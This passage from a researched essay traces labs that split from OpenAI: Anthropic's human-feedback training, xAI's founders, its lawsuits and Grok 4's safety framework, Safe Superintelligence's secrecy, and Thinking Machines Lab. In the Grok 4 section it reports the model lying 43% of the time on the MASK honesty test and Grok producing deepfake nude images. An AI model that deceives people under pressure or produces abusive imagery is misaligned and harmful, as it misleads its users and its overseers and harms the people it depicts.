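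It did so in two steps. In their 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues set out to make an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They began by giving the model a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved well. This worked better than they expected and barely reduced the performance of the larger models.

Then they built preference models, which score answers as Christiano's reward model scored clips. They found that learning from preferences worked much better than imitating good examples when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as with summaries. It worked no better when an answer was simply right or wrong, as when a program passes or fails a test. Human judgments were expensive, so they first trained the preference models on public signs of approval, such as votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

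Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added the reinforcement learning. Paid workers talked with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The team used these choices to train a preference model to reward helpful replies and penalize harmful ones, then trained the assistant to earn high scores from it. About once a week the team updated both models with new conversations.

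The smallest models got worse at standard language tests after this training. Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and scored about the same when given some. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy" a model without such training. The training also made models much easier to sell, since a chatbot that follows instructions is a better product, so a firm that hires people for this safety technique also gains a commercial one.

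OpenAI had meanwhile used human feedback to improve a model's summaries in 2020, and in early 2022 it applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Google had trained a chatbot called LaMDA with human judgments too. Bai and colleagues named these two as the closest work to their own and described how each differed from it:

| | Google's LaMDA | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
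|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | One answer at a time, with a rating | Which answer was better | Which answer was better |
| How the model learned | From labeled examples | From examples, then reinforcement learning | From a prompt, then reinforcement learning |
| Training against harmful answers | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had the same core but differed in some details, such as the size of the preference model, which had at most 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT and up to 52 billion at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues had an incentive to emphasize what was new in their own work, which makes the similarity more credible. Google's team wanted a similar kind of assistant but trained it differently.

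Anthropic surely inherited some of this from OpenAI. Amodei and Brown had worked on the method since 2017, and Amodei also co-wrote OpenAI's summary research. But DeepMind, which had helped invent the method, also used it in GopherCite, a 2022 system that supports its answers with quotations. Anthropic would probably have come across the method even if its founders had never worked at OpenAI, though it might not have made the method the center of its first two years.

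### What the founders changed

Anthropic's founders kept OpenAI's methods and its bet on scale, but they ran their company and released its models differently. In 2021 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial arm, which capped investors' returns. Anthropic became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose a growing share of its board.

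Anthropic's founders may have made it a public benefit corporation partly in response to OpenAI's structure, but they may also have wanted a form that investors would find familiar. OpenAI's commercial arm took the same legal form in 2025.

Anthropic's release strategy differed more clearly from OpenAI's. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it and released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Anthropic held back the version of Claude it had trained in spring 2022 and did not release Claude until March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. The delay was a real sacrifice for a young company that needed money, though it lasted less than a year.

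Founders of spin-offs often reject part of their old employer's strategy, as the founders of Conner Peripherals did. Amodei and his colleagues wanted, at least at first, to do less of something OpenAI was doing, and they used most of the same engineering.

### OpenAI as parent and comparator

People often compare Anthropic with OpenAI to judge what OpenAI would have been like with different leaders, or whether Anthropic is unusually careful. But the two labs are not independent cases, because Anthropic's founders trained at OpenAI.

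Both OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback by 2022, but Anthropic's choice adds very little evidence that any AI company would have done so. Two of its founders had co-written the original paper, so they would probably have used the method whether or not an unrelated firm would have found it attractive. GopherCite is somewhat better evidence because DeepMind was an established lab with its own plans, but DeepMind also had authors on the original paper. LaMDA is an even better guide to what other firms would do, and Google's team chose another method.

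The same caution applies to the bet on scale and to safety policies, since both labs later published safety frameworks. Some of the similarity comes from their common origin, some from copying each other's public work, and some from pressures that every frontier developer faces. Comparing only these two labs can't separate the causes.

Differences between OpenAI and Anthropic are a little more informative, but Anthropic's caution with Claude may have been a reaction to how OpenAI released GPT-3. A firm without that history might have been less careful. Staff who later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, including Leike, made the two companies even harder to compare.

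Google is the best available comparison for the techniques of these years, even though several of the same people had worked there first. It is much less useful for comparing strategy, because it was a giant advertising company with a search business to protect.

### The argument over adding a racer

Critics say the split sped up the race by turning one frontier developer into two. *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a version of this charge in 2026. Some evidence suggests the pressure began early. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumors had spread inside OpenAI in the fall of 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told staff they would have to launch one within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT.

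If that is right, Claude pushed OpenAI to move faster even though Anthropic was deliberately not releasing it. A rival that knew only that Claude existed couldn't count on Anthropic continuing to hold it back. By late 2025, according to Axios, Anthropic expected to reach a revenue rate of $9 billion a year and had just secured another $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia.

The founders replied with an early version of the argument for research in Anthropic's core views. Askell and colleagues, who included most of Anthropic's founders, argued that researchers once had a good excuse for not working directly on the safety of general-purpose AI, because no such systems existed to study, but that this excuse no longer held by 2021. They wrote that if attempts to make large models safe kept failing, that would be a strong argument for scaling more slowly and releasing models more cautiously.

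This explains why safety researchers would want access to frontier models, but the founders already had that access at OpenAI. They lacked the final say over how the company used the models. So the case for a separate company depends heavily on Amodei's point about pursuing one's own vision, and on whether the founders would use their control differently from OpenAI's managers, as they did for a while in 2022.

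The critics need to show that the race would have been slower if the group had stayed at OpenAI, which isn't obvious either. The group included some of OpenAI's most experienced people, who might have helped it move faster. Google was also working on large models, but it had announced LaMDA in May 2021 and still hadn't given the public open access to it when ChatGPT came out. A strong rival with a working chatbot evidently hadn't been enough to push OpenAI into an early launch. The rumors about Anthropic may have been, but that account rests on the recollections of people inside OpenAI, and the company's leaders had other reasons to want to release a product.

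## xAI's recruits from OpenAI and the lawsuits over staff, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, five years after he quarreled with OpenAI's other leaders over control and left its board. xAI (2023) listed its team's earlier employers as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Anthropic wasn't on the list, and none of the eleven co-founders Musk recruited had come from there.

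### Where the founders came from and where they went

Only two of the eleven had worked at OpenAI. Kyle Kosic had been on its technical staff. According to Fortune (2023), Igor Babuschkin had spent nearly two years there, but he had also worked at DeepMind, which he left shortly before joining Musk. xAI's website listed 12 people, including Musk, and Fortune (2023) found that most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind.

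| Co-founder | Earlier employer or university | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind and OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | By mid-March 2026 |
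| Zihang Dai | Google | By mid-March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | By mid-March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

Kosic went back to OpenAI, as the company confirmed to Fortune (2024). Szegedy moved to start-ups that use AI for mathematics, and Babuschkin started an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the founding team had left by February 2026, the month Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. By late March all eleven co-founders had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), which put xAI's value in the SpaceX deal at $250 billion. Musk conceded that xAI had not been built right the first time and said he was rebuilding it from the ground up, according to *Elon Musk admits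 xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). xAI remains part of SpaceX.

Singh and Agrawal's study suggests that recruits' knowledge mostly stays with them. If so, xAI lost much of what its founders had brought from OpenAI when Babuschkin left in August 2025, which would make the company Musk is rebuilding a somewhat cleaner comparison than the one he started. But the engineers whom Babuschkin and Kosic hired and trained may have stayed.

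### How xAI built Grok so quickly

xAI released its chatbot Grok in November 2023, about four months after announcing itself. By its own account, it had trained a prototype with 33 billion parameters and then a larger model, Grok-1, which was only about two months into its training. Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on the standard tests xAI reported, though it trailed GPT-4. Anthropic had taken most of a year to get a working 52-billion-parameter model, although its founders had trained GPT-3.

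Such speed suggests the team had done this sort of work before, mostly at Google. Kroiss led pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Wu was responsible for xAI's foundation models and their reasoning abilities, and reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder (2026). Babuschkin wrote on leaving that he had created many of the tools xAI used to run its training jobs, and had later overseen much of its engineering. He could have learned these skills at either of his former labs. xAI also built its training software around JAX, a programming library from Google, whereas OpenAI had standardized on another library, PyTorch, in 2020. Anyone can download JAX, so this is only weak evidence that the team's experience came from Google.

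The best-documented technical link to OpenAI is μTransfer, a method that xAI listed in its announcement among its team's achievements. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The best settings usually change as a model gets bigger, and testing many options on a very large model is too expensive. μTransfer rescales the model's starting values and learning rates so that the best settings stay roughly the same at every size. Developers can then find them on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

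In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as the full training run. Yang, then at Microsoft, did this work with several OpenAI researchers, including Babuschkin, so two future founders of xAI had tested μTransfer on GPT-3. The code xAI released with Grok-1 in March 2024 contains scaling factors of the kind μTransfer uses, which suggests that the company applied it.

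Even so, this doesn't show that xAI needed anyone from OpenAI. The paper was public more than a year before xAI existed, and Yang, its lead author, came from Microsoft. Babuschkin may have known which parts of the method caused problems in practice, but that is a guess. xAI also had Musk's money, and in July 2023 Meta published a detailed report on how it trained its Llama 2 models. A team of former Google researchers with those advantages could probably have built something like Grok-1 about as quickly without Babuschkin or Kosic.

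### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests, limits and risks. About a week later Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that releasing the model without any record of safety tests was "reckless" and broke with the practice of other major labs.

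Both men worked for xAI's competitors, as Barak acknowledged, and those competitors had mixed records on safety reporting. Maxwell Zeff, who covered their posts for TechCrunch, pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card and that Google had taken weeks to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had advised xAI since its launch, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but at that point the results weren't public.

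OpenAI's safety practices were still forming when Babuschkin and Kosic left, so they could hardly have brought them to xAI. Babuschkin left OpenAI in 2022, before it published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and both he and Kosic had gone by the time it issued its first safety framework that December. Kosic had also left xAI more than a year before Grok 4 came out. The founders from Google had more reason to know about such cards, because researchers there had proposed model cards in 2019. Phillips's study of law firms suggests another explanation, that founders from several employers arrive without an agreed way of doing things.

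On August 20, 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it and a safety framework. xAI had promised a framework at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, published a draft in February 2025, and missed its own deadline for a final version that May. It would presumably have published something eventually without Barak and Marks's criticism, though the criticism may have sped it up.

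Under the August framework, xAI could release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it appears to believe. Grok 4 met the MASK limit, lying 43% of the time. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, called the framework "dreadful". One of his objections was that a passing score on MASK provides very little evidence about whether people could lose control of a model.

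Hendrycks's center had helped create MASK, as well as WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that the framework used. So the clearest personal influence on xAI's safety rules came from Hendrycks, an adviser from a nonprofit who had never been on the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's framework was instead organized around levels of capability.

Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. xAI's current framework is therefore weak evidence of its norms, because xAI would have to publish one even if it didn't care about safety frameworks.

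Other reports from 2026 cast doubt on whether xAI's staff came to treat safety work as expected. The Decoder reported that xAI let people create deepfake nude images for weeks and backed down only when authorities pressed it. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer sued the company in June, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in Grok. If he is right, at least one employee tried to uphold the expectation of safety work and managers resisted.

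### Xuechen Li's files

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. People and know-how were now moving from xAI to OpenAI, and xAI sued over it.

xAI filed the first suit on August 28, 2025, against Xuechen Li, one of its earliest engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he copied its secrets to take to OpenAI and resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares. It also said Li had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing. At a hearing on September 2, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief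 Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for a forensic search. She also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

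For Li, the order worked much like a non-compete agreement, which California normally refuses to enforce. But the ban lasted only until the files were gone. After that, he could have taken a job at a rival and used his general skills there, though he would still have had to keep xAI's secrets.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, accusing it of hiring staff in order to get at trade secrets. Besides Li, it named Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied source code to his own device before joining OpenAI, and a finance executive who allegedly took plans for data centers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case, lists what xAI claimed as secret. The list includes Grok's source code, the layout of its computer clusters, supplier prices and "proprietary safety tuning protocols". A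 company can therefore try to keep its safety techniques from spreading.

OpenAI called the suit groundless. It said that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted anything he downloaded before he started. OpenAI (2025) also alleged in court that the finance executive had left xAI because he refused to go along with unlawful activity he saw there.

Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so she didn't rule on what the employees had done. xAI claimed that several employees took confidential information and that two of them had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted app, but nothing in its claims showed that OpenAI had encouraged them or used the material. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient," she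 wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a finished model behaves, and wanted Li because he had worked on both for Grok 4. xAI also said his slides covered its training recipes, which methods had worked best, and what had gone wrong, details that papers tend to leave out.

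On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed this version too, and for good, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She held that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring, and that employers would otherwise risk being sued whenever they asked. xAI hadn't shown how much detail Li gave, or even that he put the slides on screen. The first slide was marked "confidential material", but OpenAI's engineers could have taken this to refer to Li's promise to keep his job talks with OpenAI private.

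She added that even if Li had revealed secrets, and OpenAI's staff had known it, just hearing them would not count as acquiring them under the federal trade-secret statute, because a company has to do something to get them. So if an interviewer listens to a rival's engineer describe what worked and what failed, the interviewer's employer is probably safe as long as nobody asked for secrets and nobody uses them.

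OpenAI described the suit as part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk, Claims Journal reported in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed, and in August it argued that Lin's ruling set "an impossibly high bar" and gave bad actors a way to escape liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

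If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets shaped OpenAI's models. Sarah Tishler, who wrote Beck Reed Riden's commentary, thinks this may be impossible without access to a rival's internal systems. xAI's early success against Li had also made this harder to prove, because he could hardly have used xAI's secrets at a company he never joined.

She points to WeRide, a self-driving car company that overcame a similar problem as a plaintiff in 2019. Its former chief executive had founded a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another WeRide employee left. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court found the evidence strong enough for an injunction. This argument would be much harder to make about a language model. Grok-1 took only four months, but experienced people, published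 methods and plenty of money could explain that speed, as they could most sudden improvements at OpenAI.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware affiliate io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the case concerns consumer devices, not AI models. But it raises the question, left open by xAI's suit, of what happens when a hiring company does ask for secrets.

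Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates to study confidential material before their interviews and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions at its offices, Fortune (2026) reported. Apple also accuses Tan and Liu of using its confidential information to question Apple staff who applied for jobs, and of teaching new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). In an August filing covered by Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. OpenAI replied that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets and knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit.

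More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said hiring hundreds of a competitor's people is legal in California. He thought OpenAI would be in trouble only if the recruits took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI has got further than xAI's did. On October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to answer some of Apple's requests for records early, and allowed Apple's lawyers to question three people under oath. Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material and to have 14 employees' devices copied. Davila also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according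 to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reported that in late October OpenAI still maintained it had seen no evidence to support the complaint.

An injunction would protect Apple's information while the case continues, but it wouldn't prove theft or stop OpenAI from hiring Apple's engineers. If Apple's account is true, its case differs from xAI's mainly in that OpenAI asked for specific confidential things. A prototype is also easier to identify than a remembered training recipe. OpenAI has since told the court that a former OpenAI employee took confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files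 To Apple*.

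## Safe Superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

xAI released a chatbot about four months after announcing itself. Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after he left OpenAI, had released nothing after 29 months. Sutskever planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling anything first.

### The failed removal of Altman and the end of Superalignment

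Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board. In November 2023 he joined three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in removing Sam Altman as chief executive. The company nearly broke up. Within days Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and called for Altman's return. He then largely disappeared from public view until he resigned in May 2024, according to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024).

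Explanations of these events differ. Toner blamed a pattern of deception by Altman, while Axios traces the board fight to disagreements over safety and the pace of releases. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, said that people like Sutskever, unlike people like Altman, wanted to spend heavily on safety. But Hinton never worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI's leaders would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial".

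Jan Leike resigned just after Sutskever and was much blunter, accusing OpenAI of breaking its promise to give their Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. OpenAI had set up the team, which the two men led, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike later joined Anthropic.

This history probably shaped Sutskever's next company. At OpenAI, safety researchers had to compete for computing power with colleagues who ran and improved products. Researchers at a company without products wouldn't face that competition.

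### One goal and one product

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence on June 19, 2024. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. In its founding statement, the company called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The Wikipedia entry *Ilya Sutskever* quotes him as saying the company would do nothing else until it had built one.

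The founders treated safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together. They planned to improve capabilities as quickly as they could while keeping safety "ahead", but didn't define "ahead" or explain how they would measure it. According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, Sutskever compared what he meant by "safe" to nuclear safety and contrasted it with "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for policing content. He was evidently more worried about catastrophes than about chatbots producing offensive content.

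Much of this goes back to OpenAI's early years. In 2015 Sutskever and Greg Brockman hoped OpenAI would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Safe Superintelligence's founders likewise said their business model would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. In *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017), Sutskever and Amodei wrote about teaching machines to keep human interests in mind, years before each started a rival to OpenAI. Sutskever also kept OpenAI's belief that safety researchers should work at the frontier, and he didn't propose that anyone slow down.

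But he rejected iterative deployment, OpenAI's strategy of gradual release. Safe Superintelligence is therefore a clear exception to the pattern among disk-drive spin-offs, which tended to reach the market early if their parent companies had. It better fits Klepper's account of spin-offs founded because of disagreements.

The company's secrecy also has some roots in OpenAI. OpenAI's founders encouraged researchers to publish, but in a January 2016 email that OpenAI made public in 2024, Sutskever told Elon Musk that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as they got closer to building AI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, though it expected sharing safety research to become more important. Safe Superintelligence has gone further than the Charter by not sharing any safety research either.

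### What Sutskever said in November 2025

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether he still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he replied. He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the "rat race", in which companies that sell AI face difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change the plan because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI in the world, where people could see its effects.

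Sutskever argued that watching an AI do something affects people far more than reading an essay about future AI, even one they find interesting. He thought that even most AI researchers can't really imagine systems much more powerful than today's. He said that over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, and that this might affect his company's plans.

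Patel made a different argument for early release. He said aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he doubted that anyone could make superintelligence safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever answered that he would release even a straight-shot superintelligence gradually, and that the question was what to release first.

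Sutskever's answer depends on what he means by superintelligence. OpenAI's Charter defined artificial general intelligence by the work it could already do, while he described something more like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job quickly. It would learn by trial and error while working in the economy, so people would have some time to adjust.

This brings him closer to Altman's position, but OpenAI let the public get used to a series of fairly weak models, while Safe Superintelligence might start with a system that can learn almost anything. That would give people much less time to find and fix problems before the stakes became very high.

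It is hard to say whether his time at OpenAI led him to change his mind. He had spent years there while the company defended gradual release, but the reason he gave was that people struggle to imagine powerful AI. He also predicted that AI developers would become "much more paranoid" as their systems grew stronger, and would end up with similar strategies for making them safe. If he is right, Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI could become more alike simply because both are responding to the same technology.

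### The research he is willing to describe

Sutskever has explained the problem he is working on, but not his solution. Current models need far more examples than people do, and the models apply what they learn less reliably in unfamiliar situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because they can sense how well they are doing without a teacher scoring each move.

Sutskever suspects that people learn by some better general principle, which a machine could also use, because they reliably learn even programming and mathematics. Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but their distant ancestors did not write software. He thinks that current methods will keep improving for a while and then stop.

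He connected this with safety, suggesting that a model's fragile grasp of human values may be another case of learning that doesn't carry over reliably to new situations. If so, one advance could make a model both more capable and better at acting on what people value. That would explain why his company works on safety and capabilities together. He admitted, however, that nobody can yet say what much better generalization would do, and a model could also understand human values well without acting on them.

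Sutskever told Patel he had many opinions about how to build such a learner, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. In 2026 he said the research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI technique Sutskever is using. In a joint announcement with Safe Superintelligence, Nvidia (2026) credited him with leading the research behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released o1 four months after he left, so he must have known about important work that the public hadn't seen. That advantage didn't last long, because the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training similar models in January 2025. If Sutskever's new approach is different, his judgment about which ideas are worth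 pursuing may matter more than any method he learned at OpenAI.

### Gross's exit and Nvidia's money

Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors included Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

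That year Meta offered to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then its chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross had in effect accepted Meta's offer, which gave him a chance to cash out some of his stake, and that nobody else had gone with him. Sutskever has an obvious interest in giving this account. Gross was the only founder who hadn't come from OpenAI, so his exit did little to weaken the company's ties to OpenAI.

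Patel also asked how the company could test its ideas with so much less money than its rivals, given estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that his rivals used much of their computing power to serve customers and divided the rest among many projects. He added that important ideas had often needed little computing power at first. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet, their 2012 image-recognition system, on two graphics chips, and the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any one experiment.

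Eight months later, on July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced what it called a substantial investment in Safe Superintelligence, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that the company said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months because its research was now "worth scaling". This is consistent with what Sutskever told Patel, since he had also said that building the best possible system takes far more computing power than testing an idea. But even the roughly $8 billion the company has raised in total would cover less than two years of OpenAI's spending on experiments at the rate Patel mentioned.

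Nvidia said it invested after getting rare access to the company's research, which is some evidence that the research is promising. But Nvidia also gained a large customer that had mainly used Google's chips, and didn't report any findings about safety.

### No model by late November 2026

In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that SSI would launch its first model within days. By November 26, SSI had still released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). The updates page on SSI's website listed only funding, leadership changes and deals for computing power.

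FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a 3% chance that the company will release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance that it will still have released and announced nothing through 2028. These are one forecaster's estimates about a company of roughly 50 people that discloses almost nothing, so they deserve only modest weight.

Safe Superintelligence's silence makes it very hard to compare with other developers. Outsiders could criticize xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, but Safe Superintelligence hasn't released a model to document. It hasn't published a safety framework either. California's law requires frameworks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Safe Superintelligence has no revenue.

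Safe Superintelligence has gone more than two years without selling anything. Anthropic held back Claude for less time, but it had a working model that it could have sold, and nobody outside Safe Superintelligence knows whether that company has one. Waiting is also much less of a sacrifice for Safe Superintelligence, because its investors have given it billions of dollars without asking for a product first.

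The company is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have become if the board had succeeded in removing Altman. OpenAI already had hundreds of employees, a very popular chatbot and a partnership with Microsoft, and a new chief executive would have inherited them all. Sutskever could start again with a handful of people who agreed with him. He could also raise money partly because ChatGPT had shown investors how valuable this research might be. His freedom from commercial pressure may therefore owe something to OpenAI's commercial success, though he was already famous for AlexNet before he joined OpenAI.

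### Is the secrecy justified?

If Sutskever has found a much better way for machines to learn, publishing it would help every rival, including careless ones. Even demonstrating it would help them. He told Patel that when one company shows a new kind of system, others may not know how it works but will know that "something different is possible", and will start trying to work it out. OpenAI's reported reaction to rumors of Anthropic's chatbot in 2022 suggests that he is right to worry, but it also shows the limits of secrecy, because rumors alone were apparently enough to prompt that reaction.

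Nobody outside the company can check whether safety is staying "ahead". When OpenAI failed to give the Superalignment team its promised computing power, Leike could accuse it of breaking a specific public commitment. Safe Superintelligence has made no commitment that precise. Hetzner noted that its founders didn't say whether they would cap investors' returns, as OpenAI did at the time.

That leaves outsiders relying on the staff to speak up, which employees may find difficult. Soon after Sutskever left OpenAI, the public learned that the company had made departing employees promise not to criticize it, or risk losing their vested shares. There is no evidence that Safe Superintelligence does anything similar, but it has so few employees that anyone who complained anonymously would be fairly easy to identify.

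Secrecy also prevents other developers from copying what the company does well. A good safety test can't become an industry norm if only 50 people know about it, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in the test.

The case for secrecy is strong for training methods but much weaker for safeguards. Sutskever could publish which test results would make him stop a training run, say who has the power to stop it, and let independent experts check the results without explaining how his models learn.

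## Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 to 2026

Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab eight months after Safe Superintelligence launched. The lab sells a service for training AI models, publishes research, and has released several models that anyone can download. This makes it much easier to see what its founders brought from OpenAI than at Safe Superintelligence, which keeps its research private.

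Murati played a key role in ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E as OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*. She was closely involved in the failed removal of Sam Altman. Court documents that Neowin cites describe her as a core source of the evidence behind the board's decision. She served as interim chief executive during the crisis, then backed Altman once most employees had done so.

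*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, in her first appearance for 18 months, Murati looked back on the episode and argued that AI has too few structural checks. But when she left OpenAI, she said only that she wanted time for her own exploration. Her company fits Klepper's account of spin-offs born from disagreement less closely than Safe Superintelligence does.

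### The six co-founders

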